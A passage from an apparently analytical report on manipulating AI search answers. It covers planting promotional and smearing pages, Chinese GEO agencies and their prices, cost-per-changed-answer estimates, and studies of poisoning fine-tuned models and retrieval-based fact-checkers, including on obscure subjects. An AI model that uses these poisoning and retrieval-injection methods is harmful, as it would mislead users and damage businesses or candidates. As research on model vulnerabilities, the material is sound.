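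Two related experiments also made it easy for the altered page to reach the model. Kriplani (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, found that one neutral mention of an invented brand in an ordinary article could make the brand appear in as many as 62.7% of answers. But the system searched a closed collection of 1,000 articles, where the altered one had far less competition than on the web. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, changed one page that the model was certain to read. This moved a real business to first place among its real rivals in 62 of 124 trials on two Claude models.

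Evidence from the live web is harder to interpret. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) studied a Chinese network of paid articles and found that AI systems named the network's niche clients in 52% of answers and leading brands in 68%. The study can't determine how many of those mentions the articles caused.

### Disparaging a rival

All of these experiments promote something. Much less is known about attempts to discredit something, but SME Today's *New GEO experiment finds competitor sabotage is possible using AI models* (2026) cites a survey in which almost one in five businesses said they would consider sabotaging a competitor.

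In *Negative GEO experiment*, Sissons describes a test by Reboot Online, an agency that sells GEO services. The agency invented a marketer called Fred Brazeal and published false claims about him on ten established websites, including claims of unethical practices and legal action. It then asked 11 AI models about him several times a day for months. Nine never mentioned him or the pages. Perplexity repeated the claims with mild hedges such as "is reported as". ChatGPT also cited the pages, but warned that no reliable outlet supported the claims.

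This should have been an easy case, because nothing else online mentioned Brazeal. Nine failures out of 11 suggest that damaging claims are harder to plant than praise, but the test covered only one invented person, and Sissons doesn't say how many of the answers repeated the claims. The models may not have found the pages. Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would publish praise and criticism of the same subject on the same sites.

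A real roofer can at least publish a denial, and one experiment tested whether denials work. Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, invented a luxury paperweight company and spread three made-up stories about it. Almost all of the AI tools he tested used the false information, even though, as PPC Land reports, the company's website denied it. Makosiewicz, who works for the search marketing company Ahrefs, concludes that AI tools use the most detailed story. A critic quoted by PPC Land objects that the company had no history or outside coverage, so nothing marked its website as more reliable than the other pages. That objection is fair for a well-known brand, but a roofer with a two-page website and four reviews may be little better off than the paperweight company.

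Even established businesses may be vulnerable when people ask AI systems about their faults. An employee of the marketing agency Seer Interactive asked an AI system about the company's weaknesses and was told that it had high turnover among account managers. According to Seer Interactive's *GEO Experiment*, the claim came from the only bad review the company had received in 24 years. A firm can have hundreds of favourable pages online but almost none that address its faults, so a single complaint has little competition. This is one company's anecdote, but it suggests that a planted complaint could reach customers who ask about a firm's faults.

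AI systems also differ in how readily they pass on criticism. *Google’s AI overviews are 44% more likely to trash your brand* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports on a study of hundreds of millions of prompts in which Google's AI Overviews were more likely than ChatGPT to be negative about a brand. The comparison includes both deserved and undeserved criticism, so it can't show which system is easier to fool with a false complaint.

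A rival may not need to criticize the roofer, though. If an AI system lists only five firms, one that promotes itself onto the list pushes another off. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) found that unchanged pages became less visible in AI answers when competitors rewrote theirs.

In *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), three commercial models recommended the well-known skincare brand every time when all the products had the same specifications. A competitor could end this advantage with a rating less than 0.1 stars higher. Marketing language that sounded authoritative, including made-up clinical evidence, helped a brand about as much as an extra 0.17 stars. When every brand used this tactic, the benefit to each almost disappeared, but in these tests a brand that didn't use it when its competitors did got no recommendations.

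## What a campaign costs and how the costs have changed

Even reluctant firms have a reason to pay for places in AI answers, because they risk dropping out of them. Prices are easiest to find in China, where agencies sell these places openly and reporters have asked for price quotes.

### The March 2026 broadcast

On March 15, 2026, China's state television covered this trade in its annual consumer-rights programme. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* reproduces the report. An industry insider bought a program called Liqing GEO on a shopping site and invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level" battery life. The program wrote a dozen or so articles with made-up customer feedback, then posted two of them through accounts the insider had prepared. Two hours later, he asked an AI system about the Apollo-9 by name. The system repeated the invented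 features and recommended the band for older people.

He then posted 11 articles over three days: eight fake expert reviews, two fake industry rankings and one fake customer review. This time he asked for a good health band without naming one, and two AI systems put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

The second result matters more for a roofer, because the invented band had to compete with real ones. But there is no success rate, because the programme didn't report how many systems the insider tried or how often he asked. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two AI models recommended the band within hours, but the broadcast gave the two-hour delay only for the question that named the band. Cheng also reports that ByteDance said Doubao was unaffected, and that Alibaba said the same of the "core reasoning capability" of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement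 could be true even if Qwen had recommended the band, since a page that a model finds through search doesn't change the model itself.

*GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026), a newspaper article from February, describes an earlier use of the trick. A reporter invented a smart water cup whose name sounds like "all fake" in Chinese. Several leading AI systems recommended it within hours and added made-up shop prices.

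### What the agencies charge

楼下便利店 (2026), a self-published account on the Chinese portal Sina, puts the price of the Liqing program at 39.9 yuan, or about $6 at seven yuan to the dollar. The program's operator, a Mr Li, told state television that websites charge several tens of yuan, roughly $3 to $13, to publish one article. He said sites that used to make little profit now publish hundreds of these articles a day.

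Agencies that run the whole campaign cost more. 宋 and 王 (2026), in *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？*, interviewed nine of them for China's National Business Daily. The going rate was 2,000–5,000 yuan ($290–710), usually per month, for one "conversation intent", meaning one kind of question that customers ask. One agency said it writes ten questions and counts the job as done if the client appears in the answers to at least eight.

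This standard favours the seller, who chooses the questions and can decide when to ask them. When Tang and colleagues put the same question to the same AI system three times, all three answers agreed on whether to name the client in only 71% of cases. *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古, 2026) makes a similar objection to agencies that offer screenshots as proof of results, since a screenshot may show a lucky answer.

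古 found packages priced from 9.9 yuan to several thousand, and some unhappy customers. A removals company paid several thousand yuan, opened the accounts its agency asked for and published articles for almost a month. The company never appeared in an AI answer, and it had trouble getting its money back. A logistics company founded in 2024 discovered that its agency's articles falsely claimed, without its asking, that it was celebrating its tenth anniversary and had a factory.

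Agencies also offer to damage their clients' competitors. Li told the television reporter that a client who couldn't reach the top could still "poison" a rival, and agreed when the reporter asked whether he meant smearing it. Li was making a sales pitch, and the few tests of planted criticism suggest that planting it is harder than planting praise.

### What the money buys

Tang and colleagues ordered two articles about a fictitious company from an agency, then used the accounts that published them to find similar accounts. They found 1,985 accounts and an estimated 466,357 promotional articles on three Chinese platforms. About 96% of the articles for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary goods and services, mostly consumer products, health products, financial services, cosmetics and education. 北京青年报 similarly describes the buyers as often small and new brands.

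The researchers then asked nine AI systems for recommendations in categories the network targets. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the 1,580 pages the systems cited. The share rises to 20% if it includes every page that names a client, but some of those pages are genuine coverage.

Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming one client, a bicycle brand. Many of the articles ranked road-bike makers as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. At Li's price of several tens of yuan per article, the articles would have cost roughly $3,400 to $15,000, which a small-budget actor could afford. Baidu's AI system repeated the ranking in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

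Paying for more articles didn't clearly lead to more mentions. Among 14 clients with long campaigns, Tang and colleagues found no relationship between the number of articles in the past year and how often AI systems named the client. The category mattered far more, as the client appeared in 79–100% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, and in at most 17% in four others, including cat food and air conditioners. The agencies may publish more for struggling clients, which would hide a benefit from volume, but the result still contradicts any promise of a fixed return.

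The network also did poorly at hiding bad news. A regulator had penalized one client, a stock-tipping service. The network had published articles defending its clients, but 19 of 25 answers about the service's reliability mentioned the penalty.

It did better at promoting itself. When the researchers asked which GEO agencies were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that advertised through the network. A roofer who asks an AI system to recommend an honest agency may get the name of one that paid for this advertising.

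The broadcast doesn't seem to have shrunk the trade, since the number of accounts publishing promotional articles each month did not fall afterwards. On the platform with the best records, the share of promotional headlines that were rankings fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while headlines worded as a buyer's question became more common. 北京青年报 found that agencies had also begun to describe their service as improving "the accuracy of brand perception" instead of influencing a model's answers.

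### Cheap text, scarce visibility

The cost of writing has fallen the most. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) gives the October 2025 price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as $10 per million tokens of output, so a 1,000-word article costs between one and two cents. A freelancer who needed two hours at $20 an hour would charge $40. The paper also describes a much smaller model trained to rewrite pages for less than 1% of Gemini's cost, although its pages gained less visibility.

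New accounts are also cheap. Many platforms send a code to a phone number before they open an account, and sellers with racks of SIM cards will receive the code for a customer. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked these prices for a year and found that accounts for use in the US and the UK cost almost as little as those for use in Russia. Accounts for Japan and Australia were much more expensive because of SIM card costs and photo ID rules. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial". Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* lists average prices of 8 to 12 US cents for platforms such as Facebook, X, LinkedIn and Amazon.

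DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a security firm's survey of account sellers, found Google Ads accounts advertised as "high trust" for between £5 and €300, at least fifty times the price of a new account. Those accounts are for buying advertisements, so their prices are only a rough guide to what an old Reddit account with a good reputation might cost.

The Chinese network relied mostly on the reputation of platforms rather than on trusted accounts. Its accounts on the video platform Bilibili had a median of nine followers. AI systems cited four of the 391 Bilibili accounts that had published for the clients in the test, and 13 of the 62 on Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by Baidu. Baidu's AI system relied heavily on Baijiahao. An article on a platform that AI systems rarely cite costs about as much to write as one on a platform they cite more often, and may have no effect.

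Testing is cheap for anyone who does it themselves, since Guerra and colleagues' whole experiment cost about $19 a topic, but agencies can charge separately for it. 中华网's *2026专业GEO推广服务商实力，价格透明所见即所得* (2026), a promotional article for one agency, warns that other agencies add fees for placement, adjustment and monitoring that push the bill far above the quote.

Upkeep is the cost that buyers are most likely to underestimate. A Mr Wang, whose agency claims more than 200 clients, told state television that he has to keep publishing because AI systems change every week. 宋 and 王 report that the effect drops to zero once a client stops paying. 中华网's *2026 geo优化哪家强 实力 价格透明零套路不踩坑* (2026), a promotional article for another agency, claims instead that content published once keeps working without continued heavy spending. Each claim suits the seller, but buyers behave as if upkeep is necessary. Among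 the network's 111 busiest niche clients, a client's longest campaign typically lasted 196 days.

| Cost | Recent price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 1,000 words | 1–2 cents | Calculated from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* |
| Verifying a new account | 8–12 cents | Bluewin |
| "High trust" advertising account | £5–€300 | DomainTools |
| Publishing an article on a Chinese website | About $3–13 | Huanqiu |
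| Testing one topic | Under $19 | Guerra and colleagues |
| Full agency service, per kind of question | About $290–710 a month | 宋 and 王 |

Writing is the only part of a campaign that has clearly become cheaper. Li's account of busy websites suggests that demand for placements has grown, but he gave no earlier price, so it is unclear whether placements now cost more.

### Reddit posts and self-ranking lists

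Outside China, some companies get visibility without paying for it by posting in communities that other people have built. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, which are short chains of amino acids that some companies sell in a grey market for fitness and longevity. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the moderators, companies selling these products were secretly flooding the forum so that chatbots would pick up the posts.

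Reddit makes sense as a target because it was ChatGPT's second most cited site, after Wikipedia, in an analysis by the marketing software company Semrush that Il Post cites. Il Post also quotes RedRover, a company that offers to publish content in bulk through thousands of social media accounts. The ban is evidence of how seriously the moderators took the spam, but that is weaker evidence than a measured change in chatbots' answers would be. The ban also stopped honest members from starting a discussion of either subject.

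A company with an established website can publish a ranking and put itself first for little more than the cost of writing the list. Besides Shopify's lists, Il Post mentions at least six by the design company Figma and nearly 300 by ClickUp, which makes project management software.

Reports differ on how often AI systems use such lists and on what a popular statistic, 44%, measures. Germain told Scientific American that in about 44% of cases ChatGPT cites a company's blog post that ranks the company first. According to Il Post, Ahrefs found that 44% of the pages AI systems cite are "best of" lists of any kind, including those by independent reviewers. *Self-Promotion Listicles* (Ghimire, 2026) cites a count by the analytics company Peec AI in which self-promotional lists made up 11% of 232,000 citations.

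That share may be falling. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports a 30% drop in one month, based on more than 2 million citations. Ghimire adds that one large company lost 49% of its visibility in ordinary search after Google changed its rankings, and links the loss to these lists. Both sources are marketing agencies that sell advice, and a company can lose search visibility for many reasons. Still, a roofer who publishes a list ranking himself first could become harder to find in Google as well.

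### The cost of one changed answer

Prices per article don't show whether a campaign is good value. A more useful figure is the cost of each answer that comes out differently because of the campaign:

cost per changed answer = (fixed cost + pages × cost per page + upkeep) / (questions asked × change in the chance of the desired answer)

Suppose a roofer wants AI systems to include him when people ask for roofers in his town. He spends $200 on setup. He publishes ten articles a month for a year, about as many each month as in the March demonstration, at $7 each. He spends another $50 a month on testing and rewriting. People in the town ask AI systems for a roofer 600 times a year, and the campaign raises his chance of being named by 10 percentage points. The result is:

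(200 + 120 × 7 + 600) / (600 × 0.10) = 1,640 / 60 ≈ $27

The $7 price for an article is from China, and an American website may well charge more. The 10-point increase is about half of what FORGE's average would give if his articles had an even chance of reaching the top of the search results. The 600 questions a year are a guess. If the campaign raised his chance by only 2 points, each changed answer would cost $137. With the full 10 points but only 60 questions a year, it would cost $273. The size of the increase and the number of questions affect this cost far more than the price of an article does, and a buyer is least likely to know them.

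An agency at Chinese rates would charge $3,400–8,600 for the year, or $57–143 per changed answer if the effect were the same 10 points. If the agency really took him from appearing in no answers to appearing in eight out of ten, the cost would fall to $7–18 per changed answer.

To take the training route, the same roofer could post comments on other people's websites. The closest measurement comes from Graf and colleagues, whose smallest dose moved their largest model's preference between known brands by 2.3 points after instruction tuning. Matching that dose would have taken about 260,000 comments. The cost estimate is based on each comment needing a new account at 10 cents, the text and posting being free, and all 600 questions going to a model trained on the comments. The third column of the table below is based on the much more optimistic assumption that 250 surviving comments are enough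 for a 10-point change, which would take about 6,300 postings.

| | Search route | Training route, measured dose | Training route, if 250 comments were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Pages × cost per page | 120 × $7 | 260,000 × $0.10 | 6,300 × $0.10 |
| Upkeep | $600 | $0 | $0 |
| Total cost | $1,640 | $26,200 | $830 |
| Change in chance | 10 points | 2.3 points | 10 points |
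| Changed answers in a year | 60 | 14 | 60 |
| Cost per changed answer | $27 | $1,900 | $14 |

The training route could therefore cost seventy times as much as the search route or half as much, depending on whether training a model to praise an obscure roofer is more like training it to respond to the gibberish trigger or to prefer one famous brand over another. Nobody has tested this. The lower estimate also doesn't account for how short comments are or how long the roofer would wait for a new model. On the search route, he can test his pages within days and stop if they don't work.

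### Compared with advertising

Li told state television that a phone brand might spend over a hundred million yuan a year on advertisements, and asked why it wouldn't spend a few million on poisoning. That would be a few percent of the advertising budget, but Li sells poisoning as an alternative to advertising, and he was talking about very large companies.

If a click on a search advertisement cost the roofer $10, his $1,640 would buy 164 visits to his website, compared with 60 answers that mention him. A visit is also worth more than a mention, because the visitor has already chosen to look at his firm. To bring the price of a mention down to $10, the campaign would have to raise his chance of being named by 27 percentage points. Ordinary search optimization at $500 a month would match the campaign's $27 per mention if it brought in about 220 extra visits a year.

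On these assumptions, manipulation isn't a bargain. But an agency boss on the March programme pointed out that people trust the answer because they don't know it is an advertisement, an advantage these sums don't include. A 9.9-yuan package also costs less than the roofer pays for one click, and such a low entry price may matter more to a new firm than the cost per answer.

Vendors claim much better returns. The second 中华网 article says that a Hainan tea-drink chain cut its cost of winning a customer by 58% within three months of starting GEO. The agency supplied the figure and compared the chain only with its own earlier results, so the improvement could have come from a new menu or the tourist season.

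### When rivals also pay

The roofer's calculation holds only if nobody else in town is doing the same. Li told state television that an answer has room for five brands, or ten at most. If a second roofer starts a similar campaign, each campaign adds less to its roofer's chance of being named, so each changed answer costs more even if the price of articles stays the same.

宋 and 王 call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if neither had. Two roofers who both pay may end up where they started, each $1,640 poorer, but whichever stops first loses ground to the other. An agency employee told 宋 and 王 that one cat food brand kept slipping down the answers, so the agency had to keep adding articles. Cat food was also among the categories in which the AI systems tested by Tang and colleagues rarely named the network's client.

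Experiments support part of this. *Beyond the Vacuum* gave a model five pages per question and measured each page's share of the answer, which averaged about 20%. Rewriting one page with a single technique, such as adding statistics, raised its share to at most 23.4% with one of the models tested, and the best combination of techniques raised it to 32.6%. The benefit shrank as more competing pages were rewritten, but more slowly for a method that accounted for the competition.

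*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that tests with a single optimizer can't predict what happens when everyone optimizes, and that an early gain may fall to zero. It recommends repeating each test with none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the pages optimized. Most of the success rates for invented brands come from tests with one manipulator, so they probably overstate how well a firm would do against many competitors using the same methods.

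The survey also describes work by Hu, who models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma that repeats indefinitely and looks for conditions under which rivals would cooperate. Two roofers could each refrain from manipulation for fear of retaliation. That seems unlikely here, since articles posted under strangers' names make it hard to tell who stopped cooperating. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) adds the AI company as a player that keeps adjusting its defences. In that model, the contest can settle into a state where neither better content nor more manipulation gains anyone much.

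Competition doesn't have to raise the price of an article, because agencies can easily add supply. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of active accounts in the main part of the Chinese network on Bilibili rose from 349 to 850, while promotional articles per account rose only from 54 to 62. But space in the answer is scarce, so competition is more likely to lead to longer campaigns and more articles per client.

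In a small town, only one roofer may pay for a campaign. He could then keep his advantage for as long as he keeps publishing, and a later competitor might find it hard to displace him, as Notopoulos found when she challenged Germain.

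## Whether obscure subjects are easier to change

Obscure subjects, such as a journalists' hot-dog contest or a small-town roofer, seem likely to be the easiest to manipulate. A subject can be obscure because a model has little prior knowledge of it, because there are few competing pages about it, or because few people ask about it.

Subjects that few people ask about often have little written about them, but not always. When a factory catches fire, thousands of people may ask about a plant that hardly anyone has written about. A minor medieval treaty may have several scholarly books about it, although almost nobody asks a chatbot about it. Little prior knowledge and few competing pages should both reduce the amount of false text that a campaign needs, but a lack of public interest should not.

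### What each kind of obscurity changes

On the training route, a model's prior knowledge comes from true text about the subject, and false text may have to outweigh it. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, models gave the false answer more than half the time only when at least 90% of the texts about a fact were false. If that ratio held in general, a campaign would need nine false documents for every true one:

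false documents needed = 9 × true documents about the same fact

That comes to 90 documents for a fact with ten true ones, and 90,000 for a fact with 10,000. Obscurity helps only up to a point, because a model also needs a minimum number of examples to learn anything. In the gibberish experiment, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not. If the minimum for a false claim is also about 250, a fact with five true documents would be as hard to overturn as one with 25. The ratio is only a rough guide, since Tian and Rizoiu found that false statements late in training could override far more true text from earlier.

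When a model answers using web search, it can weigh the page it is reading against any prior knowledge of the subject. A lack of competing pages, as in a data void, helps a campaign because the planted page is more likely to appear in the search results and makes up more of what the model reads.

A campaign needs the same amount of false text whether many or few people ask about a subject, because the number of people asking doesn't affect the training data or the pages that exist. However, each changed answer costs more when fewer people ask. A false claim might also last longer, because fewer people see it and can report it, but nobody seems to have measured this.

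### Rare facts in the training data

The idea that models are weaker on obscure subjects goes back to papers by two research teams, both presented at conferences in 2023. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

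People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that rare facts are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents but barely changed on those with few relevant documents, because the model already got most of those wrong. The number of documents therefore seems to be a cause of the difference in accuracy. The counts are rough, since only about 60% of the documents the team checked by hand contained useful information.

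Kandpal and colleagues also found that the same facts were rare in all five text collections they compared, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A subject that is rare in one developer's data is therefore probably rare in another's. Chen and Koudas's test with small software vendors suggests that models can still produce different output from similar data.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) measured obscurity by popularity instead of document counts. The paper tested models on questions made from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and found that they did worse on less popular subjects. It also studied systems that search for information on some questions and answer others from the model's training. Such a system, if it works well, will search mostly when the subject is obscure, which is often when a planted page has the least competition.

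The models in both studies are old. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) prompted three newer models to list as many facts as they could about 600 Wikipedia subjects. The researchers divided the subjects into three groups by how many entries each subject has in Wikidata, then compared the models' statements with Wikipedia and other web pages.

| Model | Measure | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
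|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Statements that the sources supported | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | Facts in the sources that the model gave | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Statements that the sources supported | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Facts in the sources that the model gave | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Statements that the sources supported | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Facts in the sources that the model gave | 9% | 9% | 9% |

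The effect of a subject's popularity depended on the model. DeepSeek V3.2 gave more facts about popular subjects and was right more often. GPT-5.4 also gave more facts about them, but the sources supported a smaller share of its statements. Popularity made almost no difference to Llama 4 Scout, which gave few facts about any subject.

Even the least popular subjects had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, which very few roofers have. In another test, closer to the roofer's situation, Giordano and Razniewski asked the same models about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Gulf of Varennes". The right response was an empty list, but GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. A model's false statement about a roofer is therefore weak evidence that anybody planted it.

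A model's answers may also omit information it learned in training. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, compared with at most 16 of 100 in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes the model less likely to give information about people. If so, asking a model about a local candidate with web search switched off would underestimate the model's prior knowledge.

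### Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor

These studies measured what models know. In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) compared how easily someone can change it for well-known and obscure topics by planting false details about both. They chose ten pairs of topics, each pair from a single field, such as the chipmakers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They took true articles and changed one detail in each, always in the same way, such as moving Nvidia's founding from 1993 to 1990 or its headquarters from Santa Clara to Sacramento. They made longer and shorter versions of the texts, turned them into questions and answers, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 250 of these samples.

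With 200 altered samples, the error rate on the changed details rose by 34.9 percentage points for the well-known topics and 53.6 points for the obscure ones, about one and a half times as much. The paper's abstract reports this as 54.6% more inaccuracy on obscure topics. That is a relative figure and easy to mistake for the gap in percentage points, which is 18.7. It is also slightly off, because 53.6 is 53.6% more than 34.9.

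Peng and colleagues estimate that an obscure topic needs about 40% fewer altered samples for the same damage, or 120 instead of 200. The reduction is real but modest. Nvidia must appear in many times more training documents than Lattice, so the difference should have been far larger if false text had to outweigh all the true text. The result fits Tian and Rizoiu's finding about false text that arrives late in training. Obscurity might matter more in pretraining, where true and false text are mixed together.

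The gap remained when the researchers mixed the altered samples with 49 or 99 times as much ordinary Wikipedia text. But most of that text was presumably about other subjects, so it diluted the false details without contradicting them.

Their main explanation is that a model stores a well-known fact in many overlapping ways, so damage to some leaves others working. Smaller models, which have less room for spare copies, were more vulnerable. At 200 samples, their error rates rose 37% more than those of larger models on well-known topics and 64% more on obscure ones. On obscure topics, compressed models, which developers make smaller to save money, took roughly 30% fewer altered samples to change than the originals. These results support the explanation, but small models also differ from large ones in other ways.

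A developer would have trouble noticing any of this. With 200 altered samples about the well-known topics, the Llama model's score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.3 to 67.6. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues more generally that common evaluation methods hide how models perform on rare facts. Peng and colleagues also asked 200 people to tell true facts from altered ones. The participants were right only 44% of the time, and they did about 20% better on the well-known topics than on the obscure ones.

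The experiment has some weaknesses as evidence about the roofer. The error rate counts any wrong answer, so a model that had learned a fact only weakly could start getting it wrong without adopting the false version. The researchers also sorted topics by Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which measure how many people look a topic up, but explained the gap by how much the model had learned about each topic. For chipmakers, the two measures probably rise together. Lattice also has its own Wikipedia article and is much better known than any local roofer.

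### Planted passages and competing evidence

For the search route, *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports a test of how supplied text affected the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model's answers about familiar real entities and invented ones. The text swayed the model significantly less about the real entities on 73 of 122 open questions and 61 of 122 closed ones, so prior knowledge gave some protection on only about half of the questions. The smallest Pythia model showed no difference, perhaps because it knew too little about the real entities.

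Luo and Chen found a gap between restaurants and phones that fits this. Their ranking of categories stayed much the same whichever kind of false page they used.

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked AI fact-checkers, which retrieve short passages from a collection and use them to decide whether a claim is true. For each claim, they planted one to five passages of up to 50 words in the collection, written to reverse the verdict. One passage, meant to refute the claim that Leonardo DiCaprio starred in *The Wolf of Wall Street*, imitated a Reuters report that the studio had digitally put his face on another actor. An AI system wrote and tested the passages at an average cost of 1.3 cents for each one that worked in testing.

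To see what role prior knowledge played, they grouped claims by the verdicts that the model reached before they planted anything.

| Verdicts before the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model alone and the model with sources were both right | 52% |
| The model alone and the model with sources disagreed | 75% |
| Neither could decide | 98% |
| Ordinary sample of claims | 63% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the attack works best when the model's prior knowledge is weak or inconclusive. The figures are consistent with this, but the 98% is hard to interpret. It comes from cases where neither the model's prior knowledge nor the evidence in the sources was enough to settle the question, so it combines two kinds of obscurity. These cases also had no initial verdict to reverse, so success presumably meant getting the model to give a verdict, which is easier than getting it to change one.

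Another comparison in the same paper better shows the effect of competing evidence. When fact-checkers read only five passages, five planted ones could fill nearly all the places, and the attack succeeded 84% of the time on commercial models and 90% on open ones. When they read ten, about five were genuine, and the success rates fell only to 65% and 80%.

A single false passage was less effective but still worked fairly often. When Wu and colleagues planted one passage and the fact-checker read ten, OpenAI's GPT-4o reversed its verdict on 21–48% of claims, depending on the set of claims. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that success generally fell as the document collection grew, because planted documents had more competition for a place in the results. A roofer with several accurate pages online would therefore be somewhat better protected than one with a single page, but not safe. The fact-checking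 figures may overstate his risk, because a rival's blog post would usually be less polished than the planted passages, which an AI system wrote and could revise up to 50 times each until they worked in testing.

### When popular facts flip more often

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* that popular facts are more likely than rare ones to become wrong after a model learns a related falsehood. This seems to contradict the idea that obscure subjects are easier to change.

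They built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, linking facts that share an entity. They then fine-tuned four models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on false replacements, such as Lyon for Paris as the capital of France. Each replacement came in 150 questions and answers, mixed with 500 on unrelated subjects. Afterwards they tested facts up to five links away that each model had answered correctly before the training:

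flip rate = facts that became wrong / facts that were right before

The flip rate was higher for popular facts in all four models. Replacing popular facts with false ones also tended to damage more of the surrounding facts, although this was clear in only one model.

The flip rate measures unintended changes to facts, whereas Peng and colleagues counted errors on details they had deliberately altered. The flip rate therefore doesn't show how much text a rival would need to plant a claim about a roofer.

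The design also leaves out most of what makes a subject obscure. It included only facts the model already got right, which excludes nearly everything about a local roofer. Zhang and colleagues define a fact's popularity by its answer rather than its subject, so the fact that a tiny village is in France counts as popular because many other facts also have France as their answer.

The two studies' findings agree where they overlap. When Peng and colleagues used 200 altered samples to raise errors about Nvidia by about 42 points, errors about its competitor AMD also rose by about 15 points. When they attacked obscure topics, errors on those topics rose by as much as 65 points, but errors on related topics rose by less than 7.5 points. A false claim about an obscure firm may therefore be easier to plant and also cause fewer errors on related topics that could reveal it.

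Zhang and colleagues report that popular knowledge is more likely to change when someone updates it directly, which would contradict the idea that obscure subjects are easier to change. But their supporting result again counts facts up to five links away, not the facts they set out to replace. They also recorded how often the model adopted each false replacement, and comparing those rates for popular and rare facts would be a much better test.

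It is also unclear how much of the damage spreads between related facts. In another test, models were trained on 100 false facts at once and then asked about unrelated subjects. After training on one set of false facts, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model got 90% of its previously correct answers wrong. The larger Gemma model got 77% wrong after training on that set, but only 9% after training on another. Some errors that seem to spread between related facts may therefore come from heavy training damaging the model in general.

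Zhang and colleagues suggest that rare and popular facts may be vulnerable for different reasons. A model may lose a rare fact because nothing in the new training rewards keeping it, and alter a popular one because it gets in the way of what the model is learning. This hypothesis would allow both findings to be true.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies tested planting the same false claim, with the same effort, about well-known and obscure entities and then querying the AI systems people use. The tests on live systems mostly used invented topics, which are obscure by design. The tests that compared well-known and obscure subjects used fine-tuned models or fixed collections of text.

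A proper test would match pairs of real entities, such as a famous restaurant and a little-known one in the same city. Researchers would first ask each AI system about both restaurants with web search switched off, to measure its prior knowledge, and count the pages a search for each name returns. They would then publish the same claim about both restaurants on the same sites on the same day.

They would also need subjects for which these two measures differ. For example, a widely covered product released last month has many pages about it but may be missing from a model's training data, while a shop that closed years ago and no longer has a website may appear in the training data but have almost no pages left. Without such cases, the experiment could not separate the effect of prior knowledge from that of competing pages, which was also a problem in the fact-checking experiment.

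Cost would not be a serious obstacle to testing this. If the claim appeared in answers about half of the obscure entities and 30% of the well-known ones, about 90 of each would normally be enough to detect the difference. Guerra and colleagues spent $19 a topic, so at that rate the test would cost about $3,400.

Ethics is a bigger problem, because the study would spread false claims about real businesses. Researchers could ask owners for permission and plant something harmless, such as a wrong founding year. This wouldn't show whether the results hold for damaging claims, but it would show whether accurate pages protect a business as well as a model's prior knowledge does. That comparison matters because owners can publish more pages but can't choose what a model learned in training.

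## Activists, local campaigns and political answers

Most candidates for a town council or a state legislature get little attention until a few weeks before the vote, when many people look them up. A campaign volunteer who publishes a page in those weeks has an audience and little competition. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, reporters found candidates rewriting their websites for chatbots, fake local newspapers that each promoted one politician, and one-person voter guides that chatbots constantly cited. There is much less evidence about whether any of this changed a vote, and very little about activist groups.

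### How many voters ask

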